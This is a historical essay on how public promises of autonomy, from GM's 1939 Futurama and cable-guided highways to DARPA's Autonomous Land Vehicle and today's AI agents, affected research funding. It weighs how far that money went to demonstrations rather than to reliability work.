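# Promises of Autonomy and the Funding of Research, from Futurama to AI Agents

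## The recurring promise and the terms needed to discuss it

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person controlling it moment to moment. It comes in degrees. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course while the pilot does something else. A driverless truck hauls ore out of an Australian mine with nobody in the cab. An AI agent, a program that runs on a language model, takes a goal such as fixing a software fault and works through the steps by itself. *Where to?* (Weber, 2014), a history of autonomous vehicles for the Computer History Museum, dates the first autopilots to about a decade after the invention of the aeroplane.

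The self-driving family car took far longer, and people kept announcing it. A promissory vision is a public picture of a future technology that its makers use to ask for money, effort or permission now. Companies, military agencies and lawmakers in the United States have offered such visions repeatedly since 1939, and the makers of AI agents have recently done the same. Most of these visions included a date by which the technology would arrive.

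| Year | Project | Promise | Date set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Futurama, General Motors' ride at the New York World's Fair | Motorways that guide the cars on them | 1960 |
| 1983 | Autonomous Land Vehicle, a project of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency | A military vehicle that finds its own way, first along roads and then across country | In stages through the later 1980s |
| 1991 | Automated Highway System, a US government programme | A fully automated road or test track | 1997 |
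| 2004 | Grand Challenges, DARPA's prize races for driverless vehicles | A third of military vehicles driving themselves | 2015 |
| From 2009 | Commercial driverless cars | Cars that drive themselves on ordinary streets | "Right now" (one chief executive, in 2017) |
| 2025–26 | AI agents | Software that joins the workforce | 2025 |

Weber gives the dates for Futurama and the Grand Challenges. The US Congress wrote the 1997 goal into the *Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991*. The chief executive who spoke in 2017 was Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) quotes him alongside Elon Musk of Tesla, who called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year.

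The automated highways promised for 1960 did not exist that year, and in 2015 far fewer than the promised third of US military vehicles drove themselves. Still, the promises were not empty, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. Engineers are often late, and missed deadlines alone would hardly justify a history. It is harder to establish how the promises affected research in the meantime, including which projects got money and what the researchers had to show for it.

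### Finishing once, finishing reliably, and doing the wrong thing well

A capability demonstration is an event or test that shows a system can do a task at least once under conditions its organisers set. For example, a driverless car might complete a desert course. The conditions matter as much as whether the car finishes, because the organisers choose the route, the weather they are willing to run in and the other traffic, if there is any.

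Now suppose the builders run the same car over many thousands of miles, in rain and at night, and count what goes wrong. They are measuring its reliability, which is how often and how predictably it does its task correctly across the conditions it will meet in use. They can learn very little about reliability from one finish, because a car that fails on half its runs can finish once, as can one that fails on one run in ten thousand.

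Testers often count interventions, the moments when a person has to take over from the machine, stop it or correct it. Weber reports that in 1996 a team from the universities of Parma and Pavia took a Lancia 1,200 miles around Italy with the car in autonomous mode 94 per cent of the time. That figure is far more informative than a single finish, but it doesn't show how often or how suddenly a person had to take over. The other 6 per cent could be one long stretch of ordinary city driving or several hundred sudden grabs at the wheel. People who test AI agents can measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A model with a ten-hour horizon at that rate therefore fails about half of ten-hour tasks.

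Deciding whether to deploy a system requires assurance, meaning evidence and argument that its failures are rare and mild enough for a stated use. The failure rate alone does not settle the question, and much depends on the stated use. In 2014 the Navia, a driverless shuttle for closed sites such as resorts, was on sale for $250,000. Its top speed was 12 miles an hour, which Weber notes was slow enough for it to come to a full stop when something unexpected was in the way. It was still far from able to handle city streets. Its makers had chosen a use in which most failures would be mild, which made the case for deploying it much easier to argue.

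Safety research is work on preventing harm from AI systems. It overlaps with reliability work, since both are concerned with problems like brake failure. It is also wider, because it covers systems that work as their builders made them but pursue the wrong aim. Suppose a delivery firm trains its vans to arrive on time, and they do so every day by driving on the pavement. They never fail at the task the firm set, so more reliability work would only make the harm more regular. Thais describes a similar problem in real products that claim to infer someone's criminality or politics from their voice or physical attributes. Following earlier work by Raji and colleagues, Thais calls such tasks conceptually impossible, because no causal connection links the data to what the system is supposed to predict. Even if such a product always gave the same verdict on the same face, that consistency would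 not make the verdict useful.

The word "autonomy" in a budget can cover any of this work, so a funder can pay for a car to cross a desert without paying for research on how often it would crash.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Researchers in the sociology of expectations, a branch of the social study of science, examine how statements about the future affect the present. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that such statements matter most before a technology reaches the market, when it still needs investment but hasn't yet been shown to be useful.

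The central mechanism comes from Van Lente's thesis *Promising technology* (1993), which has three case studies: a research project at the company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. Van Lente argues that people convert promises into requirements, and that expectations both protect technical work and oblige people to do it. With the automated car as the example, the conversion goes roughly like this.

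1. Someone makes a loose promise, that cars will drive themselves, and other people take it up for reasons of their own. A road agency wants fewer crashes; a car maker wants buyers. They also take up the parts they like. Norman Bel Geddes, the designer of Futurama, set out his ideas in *Magic Motorways* (1940), which also contained proposals for small city cars, suburban subways and park-and-ride areas. Reviewers mostly wrote about the highways on which cars would cross the country by themselves in 24 hours, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Job 384, Magic Motorways Book, 1938-1956*, an archive record.
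2. The supporters turn the promise into an agenda, with a name, a committee and perhaps a date. Congress did this for the automated highway in 1991. An engineer working on automatic steering now has a heading to apply for money under.
3. The agenda becomes a set of requirements. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe how a diffuse picture of a possible world leads people to identify more specific functions that the technology must perform. Researchers who gained from the promise now have to deliver on it, and backing away costs them their standing and possibly their grant.
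4. The requirements mark out what Borup and Konrad call a protected space, a project with its own funding. The protection matters because an early driverless car is worse than a human driver at nearly everything. It would lose any fair contest for customers, so it needs backers who agree not to hold that contest yet.

Then the cycle repeats. The gap between the promise and the work may narrow with each round, though Borup and Konrad point out that it does not always. They also describe cycles of hype and disappointment, in which expectations grow, collapse more or less suddenly, and later grow again, sometimes with almost the same contents. The history of the driverless car fits this pattern rather well, since Weber finds that the hopes for it (safety, speed, no congestion) have hardly changed since the 1930s.

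A promise can also help to bring about its own success. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) adopts the argument of *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the technology more likely to arrive. A promise that came true may therefore have done so because it attracted funding rather than because it was a good forecast.

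Under this mechanism, the requirement does not have to be a demonstration. Congress could in principle have asked for a crash rate. Instead, according to The IT Law Wiki, it got a fleet of test vehicles in 1997 on 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 in San Diego, with operators who kept their hands and feet off the controls. If promises do push research towards demonstrations, the cause must be something more specific than promising, such as who writes the requirements and what they are able to check.

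Two related terms appear in writing about AI companies. A sociotechnical imaginary is a vision of a desirable future that a whole group holds and performs in public, and that institutions keep stable. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's vision does not qualify until others adopt it and start working to make it real. A vanguard vision is a picture of the future from the people closest to a technology, who claim the authority to say which futures are possible. Barkett applies both terms to essays that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published in the autumn of 2024, and finds that both men present advanced AI as inevitable and their own firms as indispensable to a good outcome. Barkett also concedes that close reading cannot establish whether the essays persuaded anyone.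 This is a large gap for a history of funding, which needs evidence connecting such essays to changes in budgets.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The dates in the table could suggest three claims: promises brought in money, the money was spent on shows, and the machines therefore took longer to become dependable. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others.

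**Promises raised money.** A promise steers funding when it changes which research gets funded. Steering is likely if funders paid soon after a promise and before any technical advance, and if their own documents repeat the promised uses and dates. If they paid only after engineers had shown something new, the promise may not have influenced their decision.

Google's entry into self-driving cars shows how hard it can be to tell whether money followed technical progress or a promise. In 2008 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer there, modified a Toyota Prius to fetch a pizza by itself, and the car crossed the San Francisco Bay Bridge in a controlled trial. Weber credits the car's success with helping to convince Google's founders that self-driving was within reach. Over one year the investment followed a working car, but over five years it also followed a promise. The colleague who encouraged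 Levandowski was Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won the 2005 Grand Challenge, one of the races DARPA held in the hope of a driverless military fleet by 2015.

Other evidence could count against steering altogether. Cold War budgets paid for missile guidance computers and did not depend on visions of the family car. Harvesters and mine trucks became driverless while the famous promises about cars were still unmet. Weber argues that autonomy came first where the surroundings were forgiving. If so, the difficulty of a task explains what engineers got working better than publicity does, though publicity may still have changed how much money went to cars. Some promises also raised too little money. General Motors and the electronics company RCA built prototypes of an automated highway in the 1950s but never got the public agreement needed to build a real one.

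The record can mislead in two ways. Famous promises are famous partly because somebody funded them, and unfunded ones leave few traces, so a list of well-funded promises cannot show that making promises attracts funding. Budgets also tend to cover more than the promise. The 1991 Act originally authorised $659 million for 1992 to 1997, but The IT Law Wiki gives that figure for intelligent transport systems as a whole. Attributing all of it to the driverless car would overstate how much that promise influenced funding.

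The claim that the money favoured demonstrations over reliability work is about how funding was divided, so the evidence has to come from budgets, contract terms and milestones. A programme whose milestones are all public events would support the claim, as would a race prize that goes to the fastest car regardless of how it performed in practice runs. Thais gives a reason to expect this pattern. Money for AI research is plentiful but its backers want results quickly, so researchers gain by exaggerating the speed and novelty of their work and playing down worries about safety and reliability. Thais's examples, such as the Chinese company Baidu cheating on an image-recognition benchmark, make the incentive believable but do not show how much money went to each kind of work.

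A programme that paid for long test runs in bad conditions would count against the claim that funders favoured demonstrations. So would spending on reliability from other budgets, such as car makers' own, that historians of the famous projects have overlooked. Funders may also have had a good reason to favour demonstrations, since nobody can usefully measure the failure rate of a machine that hardly works. The entrants in the 2004 Grand Challenge managed barely a few miles, and a demonstration was arguably the right thing to fund at that stage. The preference was a bias only if it continued once the machines were good enough to test.

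**Reliability came later, or was worse, as a result.** This claim is the hardest of the three to support because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A delay alone doesn't prove it, since the last part of the task may simply be the hardest. Weber quotes the journalist Burkhard Bilger, who reckons that 98 per cent of driving is just following the dotted line and that the rest is what matters. The ideal evidence would be a difference in how machines later performed between two similar projects, one whose funders asked for demonstrations and one whose funders asked for failure rates. Rougher evidence is easier to find, such as engineers' accounts of testing they dropped to prepare for a demonstration, or users' reports of faults that a demonstration had hidden.

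A serious rival to this claim is that demonstrations made the later reliability work possible. Thrun staffed Google's project with leading researchers, including Chris Urmson, a star of DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge. Weber describes the team as starting the hard work of making what the races had shown safe enough for passengers. Google also used the Velodyne laser sensor that most of the 2007 winners had used. If Google's engineers could not have begun that work in 2009 without the people and sensors from the races, then DARPA's spending on demonstrations advanced reliability, at least in those years.

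## From Futurama to the first automated-highway laboratories

Visitors to Futurama rode in moving chairs for a third of a mile around a scale model of the United States as it might look in 1960, while listening to a recorded commentary. Weber puts the model at 35,738 square feet. Bel Geddes had made his name as a stage designer. According to American Scientist's *The Road Ahead* (2016), he said the model showed how "a motorway system may be laid down over the entire country".

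General Motors (GM) explained how the cars on these motorways would drive themselves. Jameson Wetmore describes two mechanisms in his history of automated highways (Automotive History Review, 2003). Radio control would keep each car a safe distance from the one ahead. To hold the cars in their lanes, the road would curve up on either side into a barrier three or four feet high, so that a drifting car would start to climb it and then roll back down. Wetmore found little evidence that anyone took the scheme beyond a model. Still, the narrator told riders to remember that this was the world of 1960.

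The queue for Futurama was often two miles long, and about 28,000 people a day got in. American Scientist gives a total of five million visitors, while a 1960s magazine article quoted by Wetmore gives ten million. The fair ran for two seasons of roughly six months each. At 28,000 people a day, that is about five million per season, so the lower total may count one season and the higher total both.

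### What General Motors was selling

More motorways would help GM sell more cars, but GM couldn't build them without public land and public money. Peter Norton, a University of Virginia historian who wrote *Autonorama* (2021), argues in On the Media's *The Self-Driving Car Sales Pitch* that the car industry set out to persuade Americans and their governments to rebuild the country around driving. Bel Geddes was open about wanting to influence public opinion, which he thought was only "vague grumbling" until somebody shaped it. Wetmore puts more weight on selling cars, though GM could easily have wanted both. GM used its exhibitions to launch each year's models, and it hoped that people who liked the future it showed them would go home with a car.

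Governments eventually paid for the roads. Robert Moses, New York's most powerful planner, had called Futurama's cross-country network "plain bunk", and President Roosevelt reportedly agreed. Yet according to the Federal Highway Administration, the government had designated the first 37,700 miles of the Interstate System by August 1947, and in 1956 Congress voted the money to build it.

It is hard to say how much of this Futurama caused. Wetmore credits the exhibit with inspiring a generation of civil engineers. But the major funding came 17 years later, after a world war, when any driver could see that the roads were full. According to a review of Norton's book on the website Resilience, the main justification for the Interstates was relief from congestion, which was also Futurama's selling point. The shared argument is weak evidence of influence, since drivers could have reached it from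 their own experience of traffic.

Futurama may have helped to fund roads, but the money did not pay for the automation that the exhibit advertised. The Interstates opened with ordinary lanes, and drivers steered their own cars.

GM continued to advertise automated driving. At its 1956 Motorama, a travelling show, the company presented the Firebird II, a gas-turbine concept car. In the accompanying film, a family sings about being stuck in traffic, then moves into a "high speed safety lane", where a controller takes over the car. Wetmore notes that the real Firebird II had no automatic driving equipment.

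### Cables under the road

By then engineers had begun their own experiments. In 1953 GM and RCA had a working scale model of an automated highway. Vladimir Zworykin, a television pioneer, was the leading figure on the RCA side. He and Flory described a three-part system in *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*.

1. **Detection.** Wire loops about the size of a car lay under the road surface. A vehicle passing over a loop changed its inductance, an electrical property, and a circuit at the roadside registered the change.
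2. **Warning.** The circuit switched on a "tail" behind the vehicle. This could be a string of roadside lights or a radio signal for a receiver in the next car. In a finished system the radio signal would work that car's accelerator and brakes.
3. **Steering.** A cable carrying a high-frequency current ran down the middle of the lane, and the car had a pickup coil on each side. When the car was centred, the signals from the two coils cancelled out. When it drifted, one signal grew and the other shrank, and the difference worked the power steering until the car was back over the cable.

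Zworykin and Flory expected roads to be converted gradually, so each part of their system had to work in ordinary traffic and be useful before the rest was built.

The Nebraska Department of Roads installed 300 feet of this equipment at a new junction near Lincoln. In March 1957 the department and RCA agreed to demonstrate all three parts by 1 November, and they were ready on 10 September.

L. N. Ress, the Nebraska state engineer who wrote the second half of the paper, says the steering got only a brief check, but he left a detector counting traffic for 101 days, through snow and rain. It counted 41,039 vehicles and was 97.1 per cent accurate compared with an ordinary hose laid across the road, even though a badly balanced circuit had cut its sensitivity by more than half.

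The difference probably arose because a highway department could use a traffic counter immediately, whereas nobody was waiting for a car that steered itself. An error of 3 per cent hardly matters in a traffic count but would be alarming in a system for preventing collisions. Ress nevertheless believed that the early studies and the demonstration had shown that automatic driving was practicable. Zworykin and Flory were more cautious and asked for at least two miles of road on which to test the complete system at normal speeds.

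GM held its own demonstration on 14 February 1958. A Chevrolet followed a cable around a one-mile test road at the company's technical centre with nobody's hands on the wheel. GM's executives wanted something more exciting than a Chevrolet to show the public, according to Wetmore, so the company built the Firebird III, which had a joystick in place of a steering wheel and pedals. In 1960 a one-fortieth-scale model of Zworykin's system went on show at a meeting of highway researchers in Washington. The surviving videotapes show it working perfectly, but a few engineers who were there remember the cars piling up on top of each other.

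### What a mile would have cost

Bunk's *The 100-Year History of Self-Driving Vehicles* puts the cost of guided highways at up to $200,000 per lane-mile and says the work might have raised the cost of the Interstate System by more than 40 per cent. It names no source for either number.

A lower estimate can be traced to RCA. In 1960 the company estimated that equipment in the road would cost about $100,000 a mile, or about a tenth of the cost of building the road, and that the equipment in each car would cost between $100 and $1,000. Wetmore took these figures from "Tomorrow's Thruway", an article by Kenyon Kilbon in the autumn 1960 issue of *Electronic Age*, RCA's own magazine.

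The two estimates are further apart than they look, because one is per mile of lane and the other is per mile of road. On a four-lane motorway, $200,000 a lane comes to $800,000 a mile, eight times RCA's figure. Equipping only one lane in each direction would cost $400,000 a mile. That is 40 per cent of the $1 million a mile that RCA's percentage implies for an ordinary road, which may be how somebody worked out the 40 per cent, but this is a guess. The origin of the $200,000 remains unknown.

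RCA's estimate deserves some suspicion too. The company hoped to sell the equipment, and it had installed the full system on only 300 feet of real road. The estimate also covered installation but not the decades of cable maintenance that would have fallen to road agencies. *Business Week* reported in 1958 that highway officials "screamed" at the thought of digging up their new roads for the cables.

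GM showed an automated highway once more, at its second Futurama in New York in 1964, and then its interest faded. William Spreitzer, a GM engineer, told Wetmore that the technology had reached its limits "when measured against the economic feasibility". Wetmore adds that new federal rules on safety, and later on fuel and emissions, gave car makers' engineers more urgent work.

### Exhibit or electronics?

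GM's web article *Automated Highway System Demo '97* (1997) tells this history as a single story, from Futurama through the 1956 film to the cable-guided car of 1958. GM published the article for a demonstration in which the company was a leading partner, so it had an obvious reason to present its work as the fulfilment of an old dream.

The timing suggests that electronics mattered more. GM's engineers did no serious work on the idea until the 1950s. The war explains part of the delay, but it also produced much of the technology they used. Stayton (2015), in *Driverless Dreams*, says that wartime and postwar electronics drove the research. The new design dropped the half-pipe lanes and owed more to railway signalling. GM also did not originate the idea of a driverless car. According to Stayton, a company called Houdina Radio Control sent one down Broadway in 1925, with its operator in a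 second car behind.

Zworykin gave a different motive. In a 1975 interview quoted in InfoStory's *Self-Driving Cars Just Around the Corner* (2016), he said that the growing number of people killed in accidents "meant something should be done". He and Flory made the same case in their paper, which cites more than 100 traffic deaths a day and does not mention Futurama.

The exhibit could still have mattered inside GM. Wetmore thinks its vision inspired car engineers as well as the public. It may have made managers readier to pay for a cable-guided car, and it certainly gave them a way to show one off. But electronics and road deaths explain when the work began and what form it took. On this evidence, the research would probably have happened without Futurama, though perhaps with less showy results.

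The federal government's programme had similar origins. Lyle Saxton, in *Mobility 2000 and the Roots of IVHS*, recalls that the Bureau of Public Roads started a large research effort in the 1960s because transistors, computers and the space programme made it seem obvious that electronics could improve the highways. Saxton came from NASA in 1968. The best-known project was a system to give drivers directions based on live traffic, and another was a fully automated highway. In 1971 a congressional committee refused to fund the directions system, and most of the other projects stopped at an early stage.

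### Sixteen years at Ohio State

The work at Ohio State University lasted much longer, from 1964 to 1980 according to Fenton and Mayhan (1991) in *Automated highway studies at the Ohio State University*. As a doctoral student, Robert Fenton had asked how to improve a driver's performance and decided that automating the car would achieve more. The Ohio Department of Highways and the Bureau of Public Roads sponsored the early research, including *Study of electronic devices as traffic aids* (Cosgriff, Rockwell and Treiterer, 1965). The Federal Highway Administration, the bureau's successor, paid for the last three years, but the total cost of the program is unclear.

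Fenton's team also steered cars by a wire in the road, and tested them at up to 85 miles an hour. They began on a rural road, but other traffic made it unsafe, so they moved to new highways that had not yet opened, and eventually ran out of those. In Aftermarket Business World's *Technology Newsmaker Q&A Robert Fenton* (2018), Fenton recalls taking "a nice little model" to the governor, Jim Rhodes, and asking for no more than $3 million for a test centre. Rhodes said that academics didn't think big enough. The state issued $32 million in bonds and built the Transportation Research Center, a large proving ground.

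A promise of driverless cars had thus brought in ten times what the researchers asked for. But Fenton says in Ohio Cooperative Living's *A driverless future* that Governor Rhodes expected the centre to bring jobs, and it later helped to attract a Honda factory. As with Futurama, the largest sum went into general-purpose construction that was useful even if cars never drove themselves.

The technical results were good. *Fundamental Studies in Automatic Vehicle Control* (Fenton, Mayhan and colleagues, 1981) describes a demonstration in which a car started from rest and merged one second, or about 27 metres, ahead of another car travelling at 60 miles an hour. A lane full of cars at that spacing would carry 3,600 an hour, well above what human drivers manage, and this extra capacity was one of the main attractions of an automated highway.

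Besides staging the merge, the team measured the reliability of its controllers. One steering controller kept the car within 6.3 centimetres of its intended path in extensive tests, and the speed controller performed consistently over a wide range of environmental conditions. A public agency paid for this work, so the money did not go only to demonstrations. However, the tests covered only normal driving. Emergency operation mattered because a one-second gap between cars leaves very little room to respond to a burst tyre. It had been one of the study's aims, but at the end it was still listed as proposed future work.

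The programme stopped in 1980 with a 6.4-kilometre test facility almost complete. According to Fenton, it stopped because the federal sponsors did not want the expense and upkeep of buried wire. The team had also tried steering by radar reflections from the guard rail, but that method also depended on road infrastructure. Saxton describes a sharp downturn in this kind of research from 1981, when a new administration that had little liking for it took office. The last reporting period of Ohio State's contract ended in September 1980, before the election, so the change of government cannot explain why the work stopped, though it can explain why nobody revived it.

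### Norton's cycles

Norton's *Autonorama*, as summarised in Human Transit's *The Old, Old Idea of High-Tech Cars*, describes enthusiasm for high-tech driving as running in cycles of about 25 to 30 years, with peaks in the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1990s and the 2010s. At each peak, new technology, heavy funding and publicity make effortless driving seem close. It doesn't arrive, and some 20 years of quiet follow, until there is a generation that doesn't remember the last attempt. Norton objects that this dream repeatedly takes attention and money away from transport that already works, such as buses, trains and walking, and that its promoters treat "theoretically possible performance" as actual performance.

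The dates are less regular than this suggests. If the peaks are 1939, 1964, 1997 and about 2017, the gaps between them are 25, 33 and about 20 years, and three gaps are little evidence for a cycle. The first two peaks coincide with New York World's Fairs, and the third was a deadline that Congress set in 1991, so the timing of public events may explain much of the pattern.

Research followed a different timetable from publicity. GM and RCA did their main work between the first two peaks, and Ohio State's programme ran through most of the supposed quiet after the second. Veterans of the second cycle had not forgotten it, and they helped to start the third. Saxton, who had joined the federal programme in 1968, helped to organise the campaign of the late 1980s that led to it, and Spreitzer, who remembered GM's earlier effort, was also involved. Norton's account fits the publicity better than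 it fits the laboratories, although it might still hold if only voters and members of Congress forgot.

The claim about diverted money depends on which money he means. Road building cost billions, and it is reasonable to think that some of that could have gone to public transport. Spending on automation research was tiny by comparison, though it grew in the 1990s. Smithsonian Magazine's *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was* quotes a 1993 warning by Marcia Lowe of the Worldwatch Institute that government spending on smart cars and highways would pass $40 billion in 20 years. That is an average of $2 billion a year, about 18 times the roughly $110 million a year that Congress authorised in 1991.

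Even a large budget would not show that buses or trains lost funding, because legislators might otherwise have spent the money on more roads. Albaby, a commenter on Human Transit, also argues that most American cities grew up around the car and are spread out enough for cars to work in them, so public transport was not always a ready substitute. The strongest evidence for Norton would be a city or state that rejected a bus or rail line and gave driverless cars as the reason.

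Part of Norton's case has weakened since 2021. He told On the Media that people were sacrificing an imperfect present for "a future we can't have", but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. These taxis have their own sensors and computers, so they did not need the guided highway that GM advertised and Ohio State tested.

His argument about cities is stronger. A taxi takes up the same amount of road with or without a driver, and Human Transit predicts that removing the hassle of driving will greatly increase car travel. If so, driverless cars could harm public transport more if they work than if they never arrive, by drawing away passengers as well as money.

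## Research run to a schedule of demonstrations: the Autonomous Land Vehicle, 1983–1988

Federal research on automated roads was shrinking in the early 1980s, just as the military was preparing to pay for a vehicle that needed no cable in the road. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) sets out a programme of the same name, which the agency expected to cost about $600 million in its first five years. The programme aimed to develop "machine intelligence", meaning computers that could interpret images, understand speech and reason like human experts. DARPA chose three military applications for these computers: an electronic assistant for combat pilots, a system to help naval commanders manage battles, and a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, which became the Autonomous Land Vehicle.

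The programme did not begin with any of the three. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, trace it to Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, who in September 1982 proposed a large increase in spending on microelectronics, supercomputers and AI. Kahn wanted a broad technology base, a stock of general-purpose components that other people could later build into products. Researchers were enthusiastic, partly because they could see that so much money would benefit all of them. (DARPA commissioned this history and stopped funding it before the historians had finished, so it is hardly an official account.)

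Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to get the money from Congress, and he doubted that "technology base" would mean much to anyone outside computing. In Roland and Shiman's summary, quoted in the Good Science Project's account of the programme, Cooper thought it was not enough for a machine to be possible one day, because "there has to be a target date". Kahn thought it foolish to put dates on research whose results nobody could predict, but he eventually gave way. Cooper could also point to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort in advanced computing, which he did not consider a major threat but which was a good argument for new money.

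The choice of a land vehicle was rather haphazard. Kahn first suggested an underwater one, but the Navy already had secret programmes in that area. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who organised the applications, wanted a machine that walked. Colleagues convinced him that legs would multiply the engineering problems for little gain, and they compromised on wheels.

### What the promise paid for

The clearest sign of steering is in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. DARPA had funded it since the mid-1970s. According to the Good Science Project, the budget was usually $2–3 million a year and jumped to $8–9 million when Strategic Computing began. The lower figure is uncertain, though the increase was large either way. Roland and Shiman put DARPA's total spending on image understanding up to 1984 at over $4 million, only about two years' worth at that rate.

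The increase is hard to attribute to a technical advance. Vision researchers had become more optimistic by 1982, but they were still less optimistic than DARPA. Kelly and Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, asked experienced researchers what milestones would be reasonable. Kelly found the answers far too conservative and, as he told Roland and Shiman, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly thought too easy and the researchers still thought too hard. Since the researchers wanted to go more slowly, the promise probably explains the size and timing of the new money better than their results do.

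For its first three years DARPA planned to spend $295 million, with $159 million (54 per cent) for the technology base and $48 million (16 per cent) for the three applications. Spending on applications would grow rapidly later, but most of the early money was for the kind of research Kahn wanted, and little was for demonstrations or for measuring failure rates. The applications had more influence than their budget suggests because the demonstration dates were attached to them. DARPA intended each one to "pull" research along by requiring abilities that did not exist yet.

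In practice the applications also started first. The company building the vehicle had its contract in August 1984. Two of the organisations doing the vision research, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not get theirs until August 1985, three months after the vehicle's first demonstration.

### How the vehicle followed a road

Martin Marietta, an aerospace firm, had a contract worth $10.6 million over 42 months. The University of Maryland supplied the first road-finding software. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro recalls helping at the last minute with a 300-page proposal for work on the project. It covered the problem, the bidder's capabilities and its management plan but left out the technical approach.

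The vehicle was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, nine feet wide and ten feet high, with room inside for racks of computers and an air conditioner. For the first demonstration it had one colour video camera. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985), a paper by engineers at Martin Marietta, describes how it steered.

1. **Finding the road.** The software combined the camera's red, green and blue images in a way that made the road stand out from its surroundings. It then blurred the result to hide the texture of the surface and used a brightness threshold to separate road from everything else.
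2. **Locating it.** From the edges of that region the software calculated a row of points along the centre of the road, in metres from the vehicle. This list was the "scene model", and each one took 2.4 seconds to produce.
3. **Checking it.** A second program compared the new points with the curve the vehicle was already following and gave the model a confidence score. It discarded models with low scores.
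4. **Driving.** If the score was high enough, the program fitted a smooth path through the points, and the vehicle followed that path while the computer worked on the next image.
5. **Falling back.** If the vehicle was about to run out of path and had no good model, the program used a stored map of the track instead. Surveyors had measured the centre line to within 15 centimetres.

The vehicle was therefore always driving on old information, which limited its speed. The track was six metres wide and the vehicle three, so the engineers wanted to stay within half a metre of the centre line. They estimated the steering error as 0.3 metres plus 2 per cent of the distance ahead, which reaches half a metre at 10 metres. A path could therefore be at most 10 metres long. It also had to last for two rounds of image processing, one to produce it and another to produce its successor:

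speed × 2 × processing time < 10 metres

At 5 km/h, or 1.4 metres a second, this allows 3.6 seconds for each image, so 2.4 seconds left a comfortable margin. At 10 km/h it allows 1.8 seconds. *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) reports a processing time of 1.75 seconds at that speed, which left almost no margin. On the same assumptions, a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h would have less than a quarter of a second. DARPA was counting on new parallel computers, which do many calculations at once, to process images that quickly.

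For its second demonstration, the vehicle also had a laser scanner, which swept a beam across the ground ahead and measured the distance to whatever reflected it. The scanner's range was only 20 metres. To find obstacles on a road, the software assumed the ground was roughly level and looked for clusters of points above it.

### Promised speeds and actual speeds

The first demonstration took place near Denver in May 1985. The vehicle had to cover a kilometre of paved road, using its vision system for at least 75 per cent of the distance. Roland and Shiman report that it covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, 870 of those metres (86 per cent) under visual control. The second program overrode the vision system 18 times, mostly for less than a metre, so a few much longer stretches must account for most of the 146 metres not under visual control.

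Leighty and Lane, who worked for the Army, report that the vehicle reached its target speed of 5 km/h, but it covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, an average of about 3.5 km/h. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle. The claim holds only if it excludes a Japanese laboratory's vehicle that followed roads at up to 30 km/h in 1977, according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). The Japanese vehicle used very specialised hardware to track white lines and similar features, so its task was arguably easier.

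The same report gives the speeds that DARPA set in 1983, which the table compares with what the vehicle did.

| Setting | Year | Planned speed | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1985 | Up to 10 km/h | About 3.5 km/h on average in May; 10 km/h later |
| Road | 1990 | 80 km/h | Never attempted; the best was 20 km/h in 1987 |
| Open country | 1987 | Up to 5 km/h | 3.5 to 5 km/h |
| Open country | 1989 | 10 km/h | Never attempted |

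Roland and Shiman write that the vehicle passed its 10 km/h test in November 1985, while the National Research Council dates that speed to 1986. By either date, the vehicle roughly kept to its published schedule while the project lasted, unlike the automated motorways due in 1960. But the hardest targets came at the end of the schedule, and DARPA cancelled the project before they were due. The 80 km/h target may already have slipped, since Leighty and Lane list a demonstration for 1990 with a top speed of 50 km/h.

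### Working to the dates

In late 1984 DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one in the original schedule. Roland and Shiman suggest that the date may have been chosen to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin Marietta had about nine months between signing its contract and showing a working vehicle. It bought most of the parts off the shelf, including an image processor that was not especially good but was available immediately and familiar to one of the Maryland researchers.

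From December 1985 the project also had a yearly technology review, effectively a preview of the next full demonstration. Kelly also invited the press to watch the vehicle run. For the June 1986 demonstration, the engineers did a trial run the previous December and started serious testing in the new year. In the final two months they carried out more than 400 tests, including 60 runs of the entire track.

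So many runs could have revealed a lot about reliability, at least on that track, but the engineers were using them to prepare for one event, and Roland and Shiman do not report how many failed. The work also became narrower. Martin Marietta used road-finding software that assumed the ground was perfectly flat, which made it fast but not very accurate. Another contractor, Advanced Decision Systems, wrote obstacle-avoidance software that worked only on roads, so the company couldn't test it in a car park.

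The demonstrations also crowded out university research. DARPA had intended the vehicle to be a test bed where university teams could try risky ideas. But Martin Marietta's staff rarely had time to help them, and the company's computers did not run Unix, the operating system the academics used. Chuck Thorpe, who led the road-following work at Carnegie Mellon University, feared that the programme's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos". The emphasis on speed was a particular problem because some questions, such as how best to divide an image into regions, were easier to study on a slow vehicle.

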